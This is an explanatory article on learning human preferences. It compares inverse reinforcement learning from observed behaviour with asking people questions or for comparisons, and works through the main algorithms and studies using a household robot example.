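# Asking questions versus inverse reinforcement learning as ways to learn human preferences

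## What it means to learn a reward from a person

Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system learns its objective from evidence about what a person wants. The programmer supplies a range of possible objectives and a rule for weighing evidence between them, rather than writing down the objective as usual. The person supplies the evidence by going about ordinary activities while the system watches, by answering its questions, or by working alongside it and teaching it. Researchers disagree about which of these sources a system should rely on. Part of the disagreement is mathematical and part concerns how people really behave, but understanding either part requires the same few definitions.

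### Why designers do not just write the objective down

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's introduction to AI, describes a designer who scores a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. Without malfunctioning, the robot can maximise that score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back out. Russell and Norvig suggest scoring the floor instead, with one point for each clean square at each moment and perhaps a deduction for electricity and noise. That is clearly better, but they point out that it still gives the same score to a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks, and the owner may well care which one she has.

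Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that better engineering of the robot makes this problem worse, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between the written objective and the intended one, and people are more likely to deploy it where it can do harm.

The argument for learning the objective is that people can usually act on their wishes, and recognise a good result, more easily than they can write a formula for either. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a hand-written objective as evidence of what its author wanted.

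Learning someone's reward is different from adopting it as one's own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. The robot should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself. Their solution is to give the robot the constant goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that is, and let only its knowledge of that reward change.

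### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a household robot serves drinks to Alice. The *state* describes everything in the situation that affects how good it is and what happens next, such as whether the kettle is full and whether Alice is at the table. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as boiling water. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The *reward function* assigns states, actions or whole trajectories a number that represents how much Alice wants them. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a later reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

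A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines the states, the actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

All of this assumes that the reward function is given. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell said this assumption was reasonable for making mathematical progress but had blinded the field to the importance of getting the objective right. Reward learning drops this assumption. The reward function now contains unknown numbers, the *reward parameters* θ, which determine which of the possible reward functions is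 Alice's. θ might be a single number for her taste in drinks, or the many weights of a neural network.

A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state and receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. The agent acts on its *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates that belief after each observation. Hadfield-Menell's thesis treats reward learning as a POMDP in which θ is a hidden part of the state and the person's actions are the observations.

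The usual measure of success is *regret*, the reward lost compared with a system that knew the true reward from the start.

### From one cup of tea to a belief

To learn anything about θ from what Alice does, the robot needs a model of how her wishes lead to her choices. If the model held that she always picks the best option, a single slip would rule out her true reward for good. Most work therefore uses a softer rule, the *Boltzmann-rational* one. When she faces a set of options C, the probability that she picks option c is

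$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c'))}$$

where r_θ(c) is the reward of option c if her parameters are θ, and β says how reliable a chooser she is. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she settles on the best option, and at any β above zero an expensive mistake is rarer than a cheap one. Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for this particular curve: among all the ways of choosing that come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward, it is the one with maximum entropy, which is to say the one that assumes least beyond that. When the choice is one step in a longer task, the same formula applies with the immediate reward replaced by the total discounted reward Alice can expect after taking that step.

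Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, from the probability of a choice given θ to the probability of θ given a choice:

$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

P(θ) is the belief before the choice, the *prior*.

Suppose Alice prefers either tea or coffee, and the robot starts at 50:50. Her preferred drink is worth 2 to her, the other is worth 0, and β = 1. If she prefers tea, she picks it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she prefers coffee, she still picks tea with probability of about 0.12. Because the prior was even, seeing her pick tea once raises the robot's belief that she prefers tea to about 0.88. Each further tea choice multiplies the odds by another e², or about 7.39, so a second raises the belief to about 0.98. The last column below gives the expected regret if the robot must then make her one drink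 and picks the likelier favourite.

| What Alice has chosen | Belief that she prefers tea | Expected regret on one drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tea | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Tea, tea | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Tea, coffee | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 0.88 depends on the assumed β as much as on what Alice chose. If the robot had assumed that she chose more reliably, with β = 3, the first cup alone would have raised its belief above 0.99. With β = 0, it would have learned nothing from any number of cups.

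Suppose instead that the robot asks "tea or coffee?" and she says "tea". The options are worth 2 and 0 as before, and if her answers are as reliable as her choices, the robot's belief again goes to 0.88. The formula is the same whether she picks a drink or names one. But three things outside the formula may differ, and much of the debate over watching versus asking is about them.

One difference is Alice's reason for acting. She makes tea because she wants a drink, whereas she ideally answers a question to inform the robot, though she may also want to be polite or to end the conversation.

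Her options may differ too. The question gave her exactly two, but in the kitchen the robot has to guess what she was choosing between. If the coffee tin was empty, she would have made tea whatever her taste, so the belief should have stayed at 0.50. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A person acting freely picks from far more options than anyone could list for her, which makes her choice more informative, but the robot never sees those options and may get them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how much the options matter. Erna, a dinner guest, declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who recorded only that she went without would wrongly conclude that she does not care for apples.

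The two methods also differ in who chooses when the robot gets evidence. A robot that asks can do so before Alice has made a single drink, and it can ask about the point on which its belief is most evenly split. If it only watches, it has to wait until she decides to make a drink.

### Doing and telling

*Observational evidence* is behaviour that a person carries out for its own sake and the system sees. *Communicative evidence* consists of acts meant to tell the system something: answers, comparisons between two options, and demonstrations given to teach it. Jeon and colleagues draw a similar distinction between information that people communicate on purpose and information they "leak", and their examples of leaks include much more than observed actions. Shoes lined up by the front door are evidence that somebody in the house likes them that way, even if a robot never saw anyone touch them.

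Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour that roughly maximises it. It traditionally assumes that the person acts as she would if no system were learning from her, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the *demonstration-by-expert* assumption. They doubt that people who know a system is learning from them will behave that way. Making coffee efficiently, for example, is a poor way to teach a robot that is watching. A helpful person would slow down, show it where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

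Experiments support them, at least in small artificial tasks. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports work from 2016 in which sixty online participants moved through a grid with three possible goal squares. The researchers paid half of them for reaching the right goal, and the other half according to how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their moves. Both groups knew where the goal was, and reaching it was enough to reveal it. Even so, participants paid for their partner's performance more often took the route that ruled out the other goals early, on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

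A second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost participants points. Participants who were doing the task took efficient routes to the exit. Those who were showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth at the boundaries between colours. These detours wasted steps but helped show which colours were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned better from the showing than from the doing, even though it was built on the assumption that the person was simply doing the task. The participants had explicit instructions and a financial incentive to show, so the study leaves open how much people teach when nobody tells them to.

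Ho and colleagues model the difference by adding one layer to the formulas above. A person who is showing picks her act according to what an observer would conclude from it:

$$P_{\text{show}}(c \mid \theta) \propto P(\theta \mid c)^{\alpha}$$

Here P(θ | c) is the belief an observer would reach by assuming she was only doing the task, and α measures how hard she tries to be understood. Their example is a teacher explaining "even numbers". The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both fit, but a pupil given the first will probably conclude that the idea is "the number 2".

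If α = 2 in Alice's kitchen and she prefers tea, an observer would assign that preference a probability of 0.88 after seeing her make tea and 0.12 after seeing her make coffee. When she chooses a drink to inform the robot, squaring these two figures and rescaling them to sum to one gives a probability of 0.98 that she makes tea. One cup she makes to inform the robot can therefore give it as much evidence as two she makes because she is thirsty, as long as the robot knows which kind it is seeing. If it mistakes an ordinary cup of tea for one meant to inform it, it will be 98 per cent sure of her preference when the evidence supports only 88 per cent.

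### The older argument in economics

Economists have already studied some of this problem. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of *revealed preference* in 1938 as a way to infer people's preferences from their choices. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an option X counts as at least as good as Y for someone if she ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. *Stated preference* methods use surveys instead. MARBEFES, a marine research project, describes the usual procedure in its *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods* (2026). A questionnaire offers people a good, such as cleaner water, in an imaginary market, and researchers use the replies to estimate what they would pay for it.

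According to Whitehead's *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024), most economists prefer revealed preference data where they can get it, because they commonly believe that it gives unbiased estimates. But behaviour covers only what people have had the chance to do. There are no records of visits to a fishing site that hasn't opened yet. Some people also value a wilderness they will never visit, and there is no behaviour from which to estimate how much. Johnston et al., in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, call surveys the only available means of estimating value in such cases. The main disadvantage of surveys, according to MARBEFES, is *hypothetical bias*, which means that what people say about an imaginary purchase may differ from what they would do in a real one.

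Researchers still disagree about how serious that is, and financial interests have made the dispute harder to settle. Exxon hired consultants to examine the survey method after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, and BP funded a book criticizing it after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Whitehead, who thinks the book is unfair, had worked for the State of Florida on a survey to support the state's claim against BP.

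Philosophers also ask whether a person's answer to a question about her preferences is just another piece of behaviour, like reaching for the teapot, or a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The Boltzmann model treats it as behaviour. If it is a report, it can express preferences that none of her choices could reveal. For example, she can say which lottery prize she would prefer to win, even though she can't choose which one she wins.

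The economists' distinction does not exactly match the one between observational and communicative evidence. A teaching demonstration is an action, so it looks like revealed preference, but its purpose is to communicate. When Alice orders tea from a waiter while her robot listens, she is speaking, but the robot only overhears her. Economists mainly classify evidence by whether the choice was real or hypothetical. For a learning system, it matters at least as much whether the person was acting with the learner in mind.

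### Who argues for what

The idea of learning a reward by watching a person goes back to Russell's work in 1998 and a paper that Andrew Ng and Russell published in 2000. Pieter Abbeel, Deepak Ramachandran, Brian Ziebart and others then built working algorithms on this idea. For learning by asking, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) cites Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 learned rewards by showing users pairs of trajectories that the system was unsure about, and Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, who chose their comparisons actively in the same year.

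The cooperative position treats learning a reward as a game in which the person and the system share one reward that only the person knows. Its best-known statement is the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, though *AssistanceZero* (2025), an attempt to make such games work at scale, also credits earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues on helping people whose goals are hidden. The theory is still developing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines a joint regret for the person and the assistant, and allows the person's preferences to change from round to round.

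The researchers behind these approaches overlap. Russell and Abbeel both helped to found inverse reinforcement learning and then co-wrote the paper that proved its central assumption suboptimal for teaching. Dragan has worked on all three approaches.

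## The case for watching what people do

Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning start from the fact that people can do many things they cannot specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, distance to the car ahead, distance to pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a designer would have to give each a weight. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down a reward function for driving well. The true reward may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but it would still be unclear how to compute it from the positions of cars. People teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, rather than by reciting a reward function.

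Behaviour is also plentiful. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a self-driving car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. Nobody has a table of what a good driver would do in every situation, but there are recordings of real cars merging, and they required no extra effort from the drivers.

Choices can also show how much people will give up to get what they prefer. A driver who takes a longer route to avoid a difficult turn spends extra time and fuel, so her choice is evidence of how much the turn bothers her. Merely saying that she disliked the turn would require no sacrifice and would not reveal how many minutes she would give up to avoid it. Economists make a version of this argument when they worry about hypothetical bias.

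A system could copy behaviour directly without inferring a reward, which researchers call *imitation learning*. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued in 1998 that a reward function transfers better than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward stays the same and the system can work out a new policy from it. Russell also hoped that inverse reinforcement learning would provide models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) makes it a principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

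### Which rewards fit a policy

Suppose a robot watches Alice walk to the kettle twenty times. The floor has two rows of three tiles. She comes in at the front left, the kettle is at the front right, and a white rug covers the tile between them. She moves one tile at a time, never diagonally, and never steps on the same tile twice in a trip, which leaves four possible routes.

| Route | Moves | Rug crossings | Trips |
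| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight across the rug | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Round by the back row | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Back row first, then over the rug | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Over the rug first, then the back row | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000 asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. They assumed that the observer knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their answer. Call the action that the policy picks in each state a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

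$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under action a, I is the identity matrix, and the sign at the end means every entry must be at least zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition in a few lines. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The immediate reward depends only on the present state, so it is the same for every action and does not affect the choice. Therefore a₁ must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. The term (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R is the value of each state when the agent goes on following the policy, and the first bracket, (P_{a₁} − P_a), compares where the two actions lead.

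If Alice had gone round the rug on every trip, and each move carries a penalty, the condition (ignoring discounting) would require only that the penalty for crossing the rug be at least as large as the penalty for two extra moves. A penalty worth three moves or three hundred would satisfy it. So would a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rewards that satisfy the condition, Ng and Russell added two preferences of their own. Their method favours rewards that put the widest gap between the best action and the next best, and rewards that are small, with zeros in most states. A standard linear program finds the reward that best fits these preferences.

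Alice's actual twenty trips are harder to explain this way. Nobody who minds walking would use four moves and still cross the rug, as she did twice. The only weights on moves and crossings that make all four routes optimal are zero and zero, which would mean she cares about neither. Later methods all allow for imperfect behaviour in some way.

### Doing as well as the expert

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and aimed to perform as well as the person under whatever her reward is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as moves and rug crossings here. The total reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature that it can expect to accumulate. If a robot's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, and the absolute weights add up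 to no more than 1, its total reward is within ε of hers too:

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \varepsilon$$

This holds for every such w, so the robot doesn't need to know which one is correct.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is no more than ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and looks for new weights. A person can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each task, with probabilities set so that the averages match the expert's.

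Abbeel and Ng proved that the process always ends. With k features, they also proved that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The number depends on how many features there are and not on how many states, which matters when the states are all the possible arrangements of traffic on a road.

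Alice averages 3.6 moves and 0.3 crossings a trip. A robot can match these averages by going round on 70 per cent of trips, straight across on 20 per cent and along one of the wandering routes on the other 10 per cent. It does as well as Alice under any weighting of the two features, but it also copies her wandering.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which avoided collisions above all, and "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced the character of all five. In the nasty style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12 per cent of the time and the learned policy about 13 per cent, and the algorithm learned a positive reward weight for collisions. The researchers chose each final policy by inspection and had no true reward to check it against, but the experiment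 does show that the method can pick up a style from very little data. In their grid experiment, which did have a true reward, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied her actions.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical set of observations contains too little information to single out one reward, so the system should keep a probability for each. They apply the Boltzmann rule to every action and multiply the results:

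$$P(R \mid O) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\Big)\, P(R)$$

Here O is the record of states and actions, α plays the same role as β, and Q* is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes action a_i in state s_i and acts optimally afterwards. The observer no longer needs the complete policy, and a wandering trip only lowers the probability of the true reward.

The designer uses the prior P(R) to encode what she already knows. If most states probably don't matter, she can use a prior that concentrates rewards near zero. If the task is to reach a goal, she can use one that makes a few high rewards and many low ones likely. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward under one prior of the first kind, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

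They also proved that a robot with such a belief minimises its expected loss by acting on the average reward. If the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice doesn't mind it crossing the rug and that she finds crossing as bad as five moves, it should treat crossing as being as bad as two and a half moves. The detour takes only two extra moves, so the robot should go round.

Computing the belief takes a lot of work because every candidate reward requires solving a new decision problem. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves through the possible rewards in small steps and adjusts the previous optimal policy when necessary instead of starting again. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts, one that had not quite finished learning and one that did not plan quite far enough ahead. The sampler's estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and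 Russell's, and the resulting policies lost less reward.

### Maximum entropy, worked through

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to feature matching and pointed out that many different mixtures of behaviour can match the same averages. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference between routes beyond what the averages require. For a world without chance events, the probability of a trajectory ζ is then

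$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where f_ζ counts the features along the trajectory and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to whole trajectories. There is no separate β, because the overall size of the weights does its work.

Learning means finding the θ that makes the observed trajectories most probable. The slope of the average log-likelihood has a simple form:

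$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average feature count in the observed behaviour, and the second is the average the current weights predict. If Alice crosses the rug less often than the weights predict, the weight on crossing goes down. The search ends when the two averages agree. Any uphill search will find the best weights, because the likelihood has a single peak.

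In Alice's kitchen both weights start at zero, so the four routes are equally likely. Each update adds the gradient to the weights.

| | Weight per move | Weight per crossing | Predicted moves | Predicted crossings | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.75 | +0.10, −0.45 |
| After one update | 0.10 | −0.45 | 3.63 | 0.64 | −0.03, −0.34 |
| At the peak | −0.69 | −2.64 | 3.60 | 0.30 | 0, 0 |

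The first update makes the weight on moves positive, as if Alice enjoyed walking, because she walks further than someone choosing routes at random. Once the weight on the rug begins to account for her detours, the weight on moves falls and becomes negative. At the peak, crossing the rug is as bad for Alice as making 3.8 moves.

The same weights can be used to predict what she would do in rooms where nobody has watched her. If going round the rug took six extra moves instead of two, she would cross it between four and five times for every time she went round. A robot that copied her usual route would still go the long way. This is Russell's point about transfer, and it depends on the weights being right.

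Real problems have too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to get the probability of each action in each state. They then work forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state, and use these to calculate the predicted feature counts.

The maximum-entropy model of choice differs from Ramachandran and Amir's, in which a driver chooses one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. In their model, the driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and these figures can change for the journey back. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

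### Taxis, maps and car taxes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using twelve weeks of GPS data. The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. For each of the other 7,403 trips, the model predicted the route from the start and the destination.

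The model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Earlier ways of learning a reward had already reached 75 to 78 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences, whichever method was used. The learned weights also convert into seconds of driving time, so the model can estimate how much extra time drivers would accept to avoid each kind of turn, without anyone having asked them.

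*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a later, much larger application of the approach, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

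Their survey also shows that economists had been solving nearly the same equations under a different name, *dynamic discrete choice*. One of their examples is Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little to predict the effect of a large cut from past changes alone, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated other tax rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

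### Demonstrations for language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because for many tasks they have examples of good answers but no program that can score a new one. Several recent methods infer a score from the examples by *adversarial* training, in which an answerer produces answers and a critic learns to tell them from an expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a single language model in both roles, using questions with expert answers. As the answerer, the model reasons its way to an answer and earns reward if that answer passes for the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has a similar structure, since it keeps looking for reward weights under which the expert still beats the learner.

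*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses written reasoning as the demonstration and infers a reward for the individual steps instead of training the model to repeat them. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) needs only reference answers. The only reward is a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is the reference one.

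Ordinary training on examples may already be a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce expert responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions and without discounting, this training is equivalent to a known inverse reinforcement learning method, so the fine-tuned model implicitly contains a reward for every token.

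This work departs from Russell's original aim. It infers what makes an answer resemble an expert's, which may differ from what the person asking wants. And an expert who writes example answers for others to learn from is communicating, even if the algorithm treats her text as behaviour.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot may be able to learn from behaviour it never saw. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually been living in a room for some time before a robot arrives, and have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands in the way and is still intact, somebody has probably been walking around it.

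To turn this into an inference, the robot considers every history that could have ended in the state it finds, s₀, and adds up their probabilities for each candidate reward:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\,a_{-T},\,\ldots,\,s_{-1},\,a_{-1}} P(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \ldots, s_{-1}, a_{-1}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

T is the number of steps the person has been acting for. The algorithm then uses a version of the maximum-entropy model to look for the θ that makes s₀ most probable.

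Suppose a vase stands where Alice's rug was, and breaks if she crosses its tile. If she minds breaking it as much as she minded crossing the rug, she walks around it with probability 0.70 on each trip. If she doesn't care, the probability is about 0.14. A robot that hasn't seen her trips, but knows how many she has made, starts out thinking it equally likely that she cares or doesn't. If it finds the vase intact after one trip, it should be 83 per cent sure that she cares. After three trips, it should be 99 per cent sure. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains this in terms of effort. An intact vase is informative because few reward functions would lead Alice to keep taking detours. Dust on the vase reveals little about her preferences, since it settles there whatever she wants.

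This is useful because people tend to forget to mention such preferences. Someone who sends a robot to the far door doesn't think to tell it to leave the vase alone. A designer could penalise every change the robot makes, but some changes are welcome. In one of Shah and colleagues' test worlds, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery. Robots with a general penalty on change let it run down when their instructions didn't mention the train. The robot that inferred Alice's reward saw that the train was running and one battery was gone, so it delivered the other. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because it could hardly distinguish that from liking a working train.

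The inference fails when Alice never had a reason to go near the vase. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly take but directly on the robot's, and the robot broke it. The inference also depends on how long Alice is assumed to have been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes apples if she has had a few minutes to pick them, but that she hardly cares about them if she has had all day. And the method can't reveal that people want things they did nothing to produce, such as oxygen in the air.

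Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, describes a more general difficulty, which he calls *status quo bias*. The method assumes that Alice has been steering the room towards what she wants, so the reward it infers will usually rate the present state very highly, and a robot that maximises that reward will often do nothing. If her room is a mess, the robot will not infer that she would like it tidy. Shah and colleagues got their robots to act by adding a second reward for the assigned task, whose weight they tuned by hand. The dissertation instead treats the inferred reward as a starting belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with Alice. Shah and Krasheninnikov write that the robot should ideally notice where the inferred reward conflicts with the task reward and ask Alice what to do.

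All these experiments used small grids whose workings the robot knew completely. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to simulate the past in more complex worlds, and could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot using it. They call this kind of evidence "effectively free", unlike human feedback, which is expensive.

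### Coffee and teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan of watching people, inferring their reward and acting on it. The first is that a robot might adopt Alice's wish for coffee as its own. They rightly call this easy to fix. The robot's goal can always be to maximise Alice's reward, whatever that is, and none of the inference methods above has to change.

The second flaw, which they consider harder to fix, is that the demonstration-by-expert assumption rules out teaching. The robot cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad cup of coffee under her guidance. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, assume that the expert is trying to maximise her own reward, and that her policy doesn't change over time or in response to what has already happened. A teacher who repeats a step until her pupil understands it, and then moves on, breaks both assumptions.

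If Alice takes extra steps around the edge of the rug to show the robot where it is, the maximum-entropy method treats them as ordinary walking and infers that she minds walking less than she really does. Ho and colleagues found in their experiment with coloured tiles that such a mistake about her motives isn't always harmful.

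## The case for asking people questions

The simplest way for Alice to teach her robot is to answer its questions. Supporters of asking argue that people can judge many things they can't demonstrate, and that a system that chooses its own questions can ask about exactly what it doesn't know.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes the most ambitious version of the idea. Researchers would ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and have an AI system do well according to that model. Irving and Askell assume that human values, by which they mean all our detailed preferences, are too complex to capture in simple rules. People often can't report the reasoning behind their intuitions, but they may be able to say whether one action is better than another. A model that learned to replicate these judgements would have the same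 "fuzzy access to approximate rules" as people do.

They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate values from facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender works only if the system can recognise gender. They cite a study in which commercial classifiers with a 1 per cent error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34 per cent of the time. Asking about a particular case avoids the problem, because someone judging which outcome is better uses her knowledge and values together.

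Demonstrating a task is harder than judging the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person would find very hard to control. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) adds that a system that imitates people can't do much better than they do, whereas a person judging the system only has to recognise a good result.

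Even when people can demonstrate a task, they may not want the system to do it their way. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) cites earlier research which found that people want autonomous cars to take fewer risks than they take themselves when driving. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, whose supporters often use driving as an example, because an algorithm could fully explain how someone drives and still give that person a ride they dislike.

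### From comparisons to a reward

In most of this research, the system shows a person two trajectories and asks which she prefers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people find it hard to say how much reward a trajectory deserves. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

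In Christiano and colleagues' system, a policy acts in a simulated world while people compare one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to maximise the predicted reward. The comparisons and both kinds of training happen at the same time, so people are always judging new behaviour.

The reward model r̂ gives each moment of a clip a number, and the sum over the clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

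$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and o and a are the system's observation and action at each step. This is the *Bradley-Terry* model from 1952, which is also the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

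To fit the model, the system adjusts r̂ to minimise

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\,\sigma^2,\,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

where μ records the answer. It puts all its weight on the clip the person chose, or half on each if she called them equally good. Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 1 and the second a total of 0. It then expects her to choose the first with probability 0.73. If she does, the loss is 0.31. If she chooses the second, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment narrows the gap between the two totals. Totals of 101 and 100 would lead to the same prediction, since only the difference counts.

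This formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better than the other, but they sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore modified the formula by assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random.

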